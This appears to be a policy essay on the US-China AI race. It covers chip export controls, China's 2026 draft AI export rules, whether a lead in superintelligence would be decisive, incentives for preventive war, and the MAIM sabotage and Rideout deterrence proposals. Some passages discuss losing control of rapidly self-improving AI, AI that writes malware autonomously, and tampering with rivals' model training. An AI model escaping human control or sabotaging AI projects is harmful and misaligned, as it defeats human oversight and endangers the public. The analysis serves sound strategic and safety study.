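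Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the security dilemma to AI. They report that analysts worry AI could favour attackers in fields other than software, for example by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons. Several writers have proposed steering development towards forms of AI that help defenders, but Rendall and colleagues think more research is needed on whether anyone can do this.

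A large data centre is a fixed, easy target and not itself a weapon, but satellite images don't show whether it serves hospitals or an army, because both need the same processors, cooling and power lines. Its operator can switch from reading X-rays to planning air strikes by loading another program. Tractor factories have also been converted to make tanks in wartime, but that takes months, which gives outsiders a chance to notice. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine for this reason, and predicted that the line between civilian and military uses would be blurry.

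Some signs help a rival judge what an AI system is for. A data centre on an army base probably serves the army, and a company that gives a hacking model to the maintainers of public software is doing at least some defensive work. But these signs concern present use, and a planner worries about use in a crisis. Offence and defence are therefore hard to tell apart in frontier AI, and attack probably has the advantage for now. Under Jervis's two conditions, this puts frontier AI close to the "doubly dangerous" corner of the table, though less firmly than people who talk about AI as a superweapon tend to assume.

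### The chip controls, step by step

The dispute over chips is the best documented case of the dilemma in AI. It took its present form on October 7, 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The department said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military planning and abuse human rights. By this account, the controls were defensive because the United States was refusing to equip an army it might have to fight.

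The controls reached far beyond the army. Some of that reach was unavoidable, because Washington could not be sure that chips sold to a Chinese hospital would stay there, particularly since Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian firms to share technology with the armed forces. But the controls were not aimed only at the army. Three weeks before them, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the policy as containment and traces it partly to a belief among officials that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

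Beijing reached the same conclusion much sooner. The day after the announcement, a foreign ministry spokeswoman accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December, and in March 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. This language was hostile, but there were grounds for describing the controls that way. Sullivan had announced an intention to keep China behind, and the controls applied to Chinese companies that had nothing to do with weapons.

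China responded by trying to rely less on American chips and by using its control over materials that chipmakers need. In July 2023 it announced that exports of two such metals, gallium and germanium, would require licences. A month later Huawei released a phone containing a chip more advanced than many American officials had expected a Chinese factory to make. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* treats the export curbs and the push for domestic chips as responses to American policy.

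China was trying to make its own advanced chips before the US export controls of October 2022. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan called for making more advanced technology at home. Chinese leaders also had reasons to distrust foreign suppliers, because the United States had cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. The 2022 controls gave the existing policy more money and urgency, and gave its supporters a good argument against anyone in China who preferred to keep buying from Nvidia. Each government can therefore point to earlier moves by the other to present itself as the victim.

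A country that has lost access to chips will naturally try to make its own, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. But American officials mostly interpreted China's effort as a bid for dominance. They tightened the export controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when the US Trade Representative also opened an investigation into what it called China's targeting of the chip industry "for dominance". In March 2025, US intelligence agencies judged that China had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

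Misunderstanding made things worse, but better information about Chinese motives would not have fully solved the problem, because the two governments' interests also conflicted. The American chip controls reduced China's access to computing power, and Chinese self-reliance reduces American influence. If China can make enough advanced chips, the United States loses its main means of slowing Chinese AI, whether Beijing wanted the chips for safety or for conquest.

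Even relaxing the controls could look threatening to China. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which was unlikely to reassure Beijing. Within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security weaknesses in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. The administration later allowed sales of the stronger H200 with conditions.

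By 2026 both governments were using the same tools. After the Pentagon added Chinese firms to its list of "Chinese military companies", China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) restricted exports to ten American entities and took government procurement measures against 46 American companies. MOFCOM (2026) openly called these steps a response to the American list, though it also cited national security and non-proliferation. In July the ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. The consultancy Trivium China observed that Beijing wanted to limit the spread of Chinese open models abroad while Washington wanted to limit their entry into the United States.

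### China's draft controls of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents built for national defence or critical information infrastructure. It would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The draft also covers methods for designing some AI processors and memory chips.

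Beijing's draft AI export rules would cover only the transfer or overseas deployment of the technology itself, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Open-source exports, and Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, would get simpler licensing. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the public consultation closed on November 15.

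Six days after the draft appeared, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations did not open a new market. But they suggest that Beijing cares more about deciding which models leave the country than about keeping them all at home.

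China's commerce ministry said the draft was meant to prevent misuse, including by AI systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves, and to keep AI under human control. It also presented the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who spoke of stopping an outflow of core technologies now that China exports technology as well as importing it. The solar and biomedical items support the claim that the revision is routine, since they have little to do with Mythos or the Pentagon. But the draft also singles out world-leading AI models, four years after the United States restricted exports of the best chips, which makes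 it hard to separate from the rivalry.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia quoted by Chan, called the draft a possible response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over technology. The timing is also consistent with concern about safety more than competition. AsiaOne reported that Mythos had prompted Chinese companies to seek versions of their own. If they succeed, a Chinese government that fears such models would have reason to stop companies from letting anyone in the world download them.

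American officials could still find the draft alarming. Open weights let foreign laboratories download and test Chinese models, as US government testers did with DeepSeek. If China published fewer of its best models, Washington would know less about them and might suspect that Beijing was reserving them for the army. The draft would otherwise do little direct damage to the United States, because American companies have better models and some American politicians already want fewer Chinese models in circulation. It is therefore a milder step than the chip controls, which withheld something China badly needed.

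### Frightened states and ambitious ones

The explanation so far assumes that both governments mainly want safety. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis called the theory built on this assumption the spiral model and contrasted it with the deterrence model. In the spiral model, two states scare each other into arming, and threats make matters worse. In the deterrence model, one state wants to dominate and advances wherever the other looks weak. Historians often cite Europe before 1914 as an example of a spiral and Nazi Germany as an example of a state that no reassurance would have satisfied.

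The right American policy depends on whether China wants security or dominance. If it wants only security, the United States should loosen at least some chip controls, give narrow reasons for the rest and offer China a share in defences such as early warnings about software flaws. If it wants dominance, those steps would hand computing power and useful information to an adversary, and Washington should tighten the controls and show that it will not back down. Chinese officials face the same choice about the United States. A government that misjudges its rival will either turn a frightened one into an enemy or make an ambitious one stronger.

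A frightened state and an ambitious one can behave alike. When attackers have the advantage, a state that cares only about survival may still want the largest possible lead, because it expects to suffer if it falls behind. Governments also contain people with different aims, and the balance among them can change. Some measures are safe to take against either kind of rival. For example, a country can repair its hospital software and guard its power stations, which protects it from an ambitious rival without giving a frightened one much to fear. Most of what the two governments do with frontier AI is less clearly defensive, so they have to judge each other's aims from other evidence.

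### What China seems to want

The best evidence that China is not racing for superintelligence is its "AI Plus" programme. Transformer reports that the programme does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent aims are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which enriched many countries without giving any one of them a permanent lead.

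A government can hide its intentions in its plans, so how Beijing uses its money and chips deserves more weight. Transformer notes that Beijing has not concentrated the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably require. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models bigger will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, both think that a general intelligence will need a body to act in the physical world.

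Other evidence points towards rivalry. In its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the State Council called the technology a new focus of international competition. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi described AI as a strategic technology and called for self-reliance in the chips and software behind it. In his September essay, Chen treated AI as a source of military advantage. These statements present AI as more than a utility like electricity, though none of them is a plan to dominate the world.

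Chinese company leaders are more ambitious than the government's planners. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. These statements show that Chinese engineers and investors share this goal with American ones, but not that the state has adopted it. A government that can steer its companies could still adopt the goal later without much public warning.

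Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". They also find less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. This seems right as a description of China's public conduct, but China's restraint could reflect a shortage of chips and money as much as a lack of interest in racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. An American official who supports the chip controls can argue that they are the reason China is not racing, while a critic can point out that China shows little sign of wanting to. The public record cannot settle this, because nobody has seen how Beijing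 would act with unlimited chips.

### What the United States seems to want

American documents use far more competitive language. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It adds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues quote a more recent and simpler statement from President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

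*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites US defence chief Pete Hegseth's view that military AI will be a race in which speed wins, and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. It also quotes Vice President Vance's concern that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Vance was describing a fear, but people who are afraid of losing often talk about winning, so a Chinese reader could miss the fear. A reader who recognised it could still decide that a frightened superpower is no less dangerous.

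However, American officials disagree about what winning means. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, defined it as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology. On this view, dominance is closer to Microsoft's position in office software than to conquest, and selling chips to China helps achieve it. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the government has not consistently raced. If officials had believed that a few months' lead would decide the century, they would probably not have approved the H200 sales.

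People outside the government have described harsher aims. Transformer summarises a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible strategy for a coalition of democracies. Its members would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democratic, and confront those that refused with a superior, AI-equipped military. The essay was not government policy. But the Communist Party already fears for its hold on power, and Amodei, the head of a company that supplied the Pentagon, was discussing how AI might end authoritarian rule. Someone in Beijing could cite the essay as strong evidence that American aims are not defensive.

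On public evidence, the United States looks more like it is racing, and China more like it is catching up. Part of the difference comes from their political systems. American officials, executives and commissions argue in public and compete for attention, so some make extreme statements, whereas China publishes plans that officials have edited for months. Comparing the two records directly would make almost any open country look more aggressive than a closed one. Even so, the US government itself chose the word "dominance" for its national strategy.

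### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some scholars think this language helps cause the problem. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an actual race and the description of AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. They looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a long passage stating that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remained one.

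He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the strong version of the story are in the West. Many of them benefit from it through investments or lighter regulation. He says the race that does exist is mostly among American companies. Transformer gives an early example of such promotion. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI, which he likened to the Manhattan Project, and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch.

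Arbel and Tokson explain how a fictional AI race could become real. If American leaders believe they are in a race, they spend more and restrict China. Chinese leaders see this, conclude that Washington has hostile aims, and increase their own efforts. Americans then point to the Chinese increase as proof that they were right. Arbel and Tokson say the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma. They also doubt that the metaphor fits, because AI has no finish line and discoveries leak quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, but competitors knew where to look once they learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

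The words have had at least one visible effect in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the Washington think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan appeared. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant had complained that the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark from one meeting, but it shows a plausible way for American wording to weaken the Chinese officials whom Washington would most like to see prevail.

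The usual reply is that money and military interest would exist whatever anyone said. Even Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the language reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Transformer also says American fear of losing a race began with that announcement in 2017, so a Chinese state document helped start the story that Western companies later found useful. A literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that officials and policy experts adopt the story mainly because they see AI as important to national security. It also reports critics' view that the story exaggerates Chinese abilities and serves commercial interests. People who favour racing add that China would race whatever the United States did, a claim the essay *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines.

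Armies had practical reasons to want AI long before *Winning the Race* appeared. AI can sort satellite images, plan supplies and find weak points in a network, and generals would want those abilities without the race metaphor. American companies would keep building larger models for customers even if nobody mentioned China, and Chinese planners would still watch the models improve. The critics' own evidence weakens their argument, because if the fastest race is among American companies, a more conciliatory tone in Washington would not stop it, and the resulting models would still worry Beijing.

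The case that the race is a Western fiction has also weakened since 2025. Much of the evidence for it predates Mythos, Chen's essay and the October draft, all of which show Beijing treating advanced AI as a security matter. Rendall and colleagues, writing after Mythos and Chen's essay, still find no Chinese sprint towards superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the study on which the Transformer article draws, so the agreement among these sceptical works is weaker evidence than three separate investigations would be.

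In the chip dispute, actions seem to have mattered more than slogans, since Chinese officials mostly complain about blacklists, export controls and closed models. But American officials' statements shaped how they interpreted those actions. A restriction on chips could have meant that Washington was worried about missiles or that it wanted to keep China permanently behind, and Sullivan's speech made the second reading much easier to believe. Lutnick's remark had the same effect on an offer that might otherwise have looked friendly. Foreign officials rely on what a data centre's owners say because the building reveals far less about its purpose than a row of tanks at the border does.

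## Whether being first would be decisive, and the temptation to strike first

A rival's lead in AI is most alarming if it could become permanent. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised the idea, defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Most American arguments for racing assume that the first state to build AGI or superintelligence would gain such an advantage. If that is right, a government could reasonably take enormous risks to come first or to stop a rival from doing so.

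In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) challenge the assumption that being first would be decisive. It depends on four steps: AI becomes good enough to speed up AI research, a small lead therefore grows into a large one, the large lead turns into military power, and the rival can neither catch up nor deter an attack in time. Someone who gave each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps hold, would give the whole argument only a 24% chance. But a defence ministry would still find a 24% chance of foreign domination hard to accept.

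### From a small lead to a large one

AI already helps with AI research, so people mostly disagree about what will happen when it can do the research alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working around the clock. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year.

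Suppose one country reaches that point six months before another and, in those six months, makes as much progress as used to take five years. Its six-month lead would then put its systems five years ahead of its rival's, measured at the old pace.

AI research might not speed up that much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work suggesting that extra computing power and data bring smaller and smaller gains, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. More efficient training methods could offset this, since each generation of AI might find better methods for the next, but those discoveries could become harder too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, and nobody has the evidence to settle it.

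Copying is a stronger objection, because a state that steals the leader's weights catches up at once. In 2025, specialists generally put the leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a company was very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider it implausible to keep out a superpower, because doing so could take years and would require companies to remove their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. Ideas leak as well, as DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's o1 showed.

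However, stealing a model's weights doesn't provide the chips needed to run it. A country with a fifth of its rival's hardware could run artificial researchers as good as its rival's, but only a fifth as many, so theft would shrink the rival's lead but not necessarily eliminate it.

A state has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and it might lose control if the AI improves very fast. Hendrycks and colleagues think that under full-speed automated research, losing control is "highly likely and the default". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this risk weakens the case for racing. Only a sudden leap could be decisive, since other states can keep up with gradual improvement, but a sudden leap also makes the AI hardest to control.

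### From better AI to military power

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others while leaving their nuclear arsenals intact, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome those arsenals, for example with technology that reveals where missile submarines are hiding. They expect superintelligence to speed up the invention of such weapons.

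Armies adopt inventions slowly, though, as the Stanford political scientist James Fearon points out in his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If an AI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, people would still have to build factories, rearrange production and retrain units, and they would disagree about thousands of small decisions. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, also took a long time to change the balance of military power. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in another RAND study, suggest that the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI's potential.

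A lead in AI could be put to use fastest in cyberattacks, because software needs no factory. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations. He attributes this mainly to a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to relieve. Mythos supports both points, since it wrote exploits cheaply but still needed human help against well-defended networks. A later model may not need that help, which would give its owner a serious advantage in a war, at least until the other side repaired its systems.

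### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that a state can destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet Washington cannot safely invade it. In the past, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers, but Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a richer and better-armed state can lose to one that cares more about the outcome.

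To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with superior AI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could respond, or stop nearly every weapon sent in reply. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target. As a rough illustration, if a strike needed 1,000 independent steps and each had a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37%. The attacker could plan backups, but the defender could add decoys and keep moving its weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, one of Fearon's colleagues suggests, countries could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

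Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. Russia, worried about American defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance. That would preserve deterrence, but Fearon accepts that efforts to restore it could be dangerous as well as expensive.

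He refuses to argue with claims that AI could do anything the laws of physics allow. If it could control the minds of foreign leaders, no defence would be possible, and people could not safely trust their own government with it either. His refusal is fair as a rule of debate, but it doesn't make such abilities impossible. Because testing is difficult, neither an attacker nor its target can be sure whether a disarming strike would succeed. Chinese leaders have more reason than American ones to worry that it would, because their arsenal is smaller.

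Nuclear weapons also do not deter every attack. Fearon thinks AI could help a state seize territory from a country without them, or win a fight over land that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A large but temporary advantage in a regional war is therefore much more plausible than domination of a nuclear-armed rival.

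Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing suppose, though still possible. They think getting far ahead would be hard partly because a frightened rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. In that case, the world would avoid domination only because of an attack.

### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

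Fearon explained the logic of such attacks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a state that is gaining power may be unable to make a binding promise not to use that power later, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it at the start. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize in both periods, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.2. A state with a 70% chance of winning now can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from war.

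To keep the peace, its rival can give up the whole prize in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger and will concede only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. What that is depends on how far the declining state's chance of winning has fallen:

- If it has fallen to 10%, fighting later would bring 0.1 − 0.2, which is less than nothing, so the rival concedes nothing. Peace is worth at most 1.0, and the declining state attacks now.
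- If it has fallen only to 50%, fighting later would bring 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rival has to concede that much. Peace can be worth 1.3, and the declining state has no need to attack.

In this example, the declining state attacks if it expects its chance to fall below 40%. The attack is wasteful because the two states would share a total of 2 in peace but only 1.6 after a war. The rising state would be willing to promise a little over 0.2 of the second prize to avoid the fight. But once it was strong, it would have no reason to hand over that share, and both sides know this from the start.

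The example assumes that both sides know these chances, can divide the prize, value the future as much as the present and care only about average results. It also assumes that the first war is final and that the stronger state sets the terms in the second period. If the damage from war is 0.5 instead of 0.2, fighting now brings the state only 0.9, and it keeps the peace however weak it expects to become. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that.

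Doubt about the future also restrains the declining state. Suppose it doesn't know whether its chance will fall to 10% or stay at 70%. With a war cost of 0.2, it attacks only if it thinks the fall is more than 60% likely. If the fall depends on all four steps towards a decisive advantage, a leader would have to be nearly 90% sure of each step to reach that figure.

A government that expects its rival to build superintelligence could believe it is in the first of the two cases. The rival could promise not to abuse its new power, but nobody could enforce that promise on a state that can dominate everyone else.

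### Prevention, pre-emption and sabotage

A government launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, and a pre-emptive attack to get ahead of an assault that the rival seems about to launch. Israel described its 1967 strike on Egypt's air force as pre-emptive, whereas its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, since Iraq was years away from a bomb. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter of the same collection, notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the difference. Katzke and Futerman, for example, describe an attack on an unfinished American superintelligence project as pre-emptive, though by these definitions it would be preventive.

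Sabotage damages a project by covert or deniable means, without open fighting between armed forces. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. A missile strike on a data centre would be an open act of war. Some cases fall in between, such as a cyberattack on the power station that supplies a data centre, or the assassination of a researcher. Mueller suggests judging such acts by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can tell who was responsible.

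Sabotage is tempting because it seems to avoid much of the harm that normally deters states from going to war. An attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. But the attacks that are easiest to hide probably also do the least damage, so a state that feared for its survival might not think they were enough.

Governments have thought about preventive attacks on rivals' technology more often than they have carried them out. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States then accepted a nuclear-armed China, which suggests that leaders may tolerate a loss of relative power they had once thought intolerable.

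Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. It might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive early work, learn from or steal the results, and then use them more effectively. An attack would destroy some of what it hoped to copy. Waiting would fit Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy, though its leaders could change their minds if they came to believe that coming second would be fatal.

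Governments' beliefs about AGI might matter more than the technology itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government during a fictional AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Participants do not have to live with the consequences of their advice, but real officials, like them, would have to decide before anyone knew what the technology could do.

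Claims that the winner of the AGI race will dominate the world give the country in second place more reason to consider an attack, so Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He recognises that this is difficult for Washington, because companies looking for investment have strong incentives to oversell it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to disable its project. Rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or feared that its owners would lose control of the AI. If every government understood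 this, none would try.

They consider this a description of the present as much as a proposal, because AI projects are so exposed. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with data, weights or training, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply.
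4. Missiles destroy data centres or their power stations.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The three men think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. Whether the threat would keep the peace depends on whether states can detect a dangerous project, whether sabotage would stop it, and whether escalation would remain limited.

#### Detection

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also states that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Satellite images would not reveal a data centre's purpose, and some progress comes from better algorithms, which a team can develop in an ordinary building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that a government could mistake a data centre for the site of the dangerous project and fire missiles at it.

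Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only an undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. They also think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. An AI inspector might one day check a facility's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, without revealing secrets. They admit this is speculative. The point about Slack is convincing for an ordinary company, but a state project that expected sabotage would probably stop using it.

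#### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that data centres are vulnerable. They say nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still damage it. Training runs also fail or disappoint without any sabotage, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

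Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, well-aimed damage, even in wars between states skilled at them. A well-funded project could use AI to repair its flaws. As algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need one enormous cluster, which would leave saboteurs without obvious targets. They therefore expect MAIM to slow AI at best. MAIM's designers partly agree, since they do not intend the standoff to last decades and want states to use the time to develop ways of checking each other's projects.

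Secrecy protects a saboteur but also weakens deterrence. If a laboratory thinks its model failed because of an ordinary engineering mistake, it learns nothing about its rival's resolve and tries again. To deter, a state has to show that it is willing and able to interfere, but doing so gives the victim reason to blame it for the sabotage.

The threat may also be stronger against China than against the United States. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is so large and varied that an attacker would need more than a few small strikes to cripple it. China has less computing power, and a Chinese project that concentrated its scarce chips in a few places would be easier to disable.

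#### Escalation

If AI projects became resistant to hackers and insiders, a rival state could stop one only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call such a situation dangerously unstable. A nuclear-armed government that had just lost its best data centre to a missile strike might not interpret the attack as a limited message about AI. There is also no obvious moment for a rival to issue a warning, because AI improves gradually and the rival would have to decide which advance went too far.

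Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain their escalation ladders in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and develop better cyberweapons so that nobody has to resort to missiles. These are sensible precautions, but they require rivals to agree in peacetime on which of each other's facilities would be legitimate targets. That much cooperation weakens the system's supposed advantage of working without lengthy treaty talks. Elsewhere they acknowledge that defining the thresholds and watching rival projects are "wicked" problems, meaning that no purely technical fix will solve them.

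Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which danger is greater. MAIM is more convincing as a warning to anyone planning to rush to superintelligence in secret than as a way to keep two frightened governments calm. It also works only if leaders believe that advanced AI would be decisive or catastrophic, and that belief also makes preventive war tempting.

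### Making second place survivable

A government has less reason to attack if it expects to survive coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds an American policy around this idea. It draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. Nuclear planners want forces that can "ride out" a first strike and still respond, because a state that has them does not need to fire early.

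Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare its armed forces to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Frelinger and Mueller want the strategy to help the country avoid disaster however the race goes and keep as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow it.

In the two-prize example, such preparations would raise the declining state's later chance of winning from 10% to 50%. It could then expect 1.3 from peace instead of 1.0, so it would no longer gain by attacking. Preparations also have an important advantage over an agreement, because they don't depend on a newly dominant rival keeping its promises.

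But the preparations would have to protect both countries. If only the United States could ride out a rival's breakthrough, its leaders would be less tempted to attack China, but Chinese leaders would have as much reason as before to fear an American breakthrough. China would need secure nuclear forces, well-defended networks and enough computing power to recover from an attack. Many American officials would see at least some of these as threats, and the chip controls directly limit China's computing power. A serious version of Rideout might therefore require Washington to accept a stronger China than it now wants.

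Rideout and MAIM also take opposite approaches to vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable, and suggest formal understandings not to fortify them. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences. Frelinger and Mueller want to reduce vulnerability. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* is closer to their position, and offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mueller pointed out in his earlier chapter that a state cannot maximise both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures a rival.

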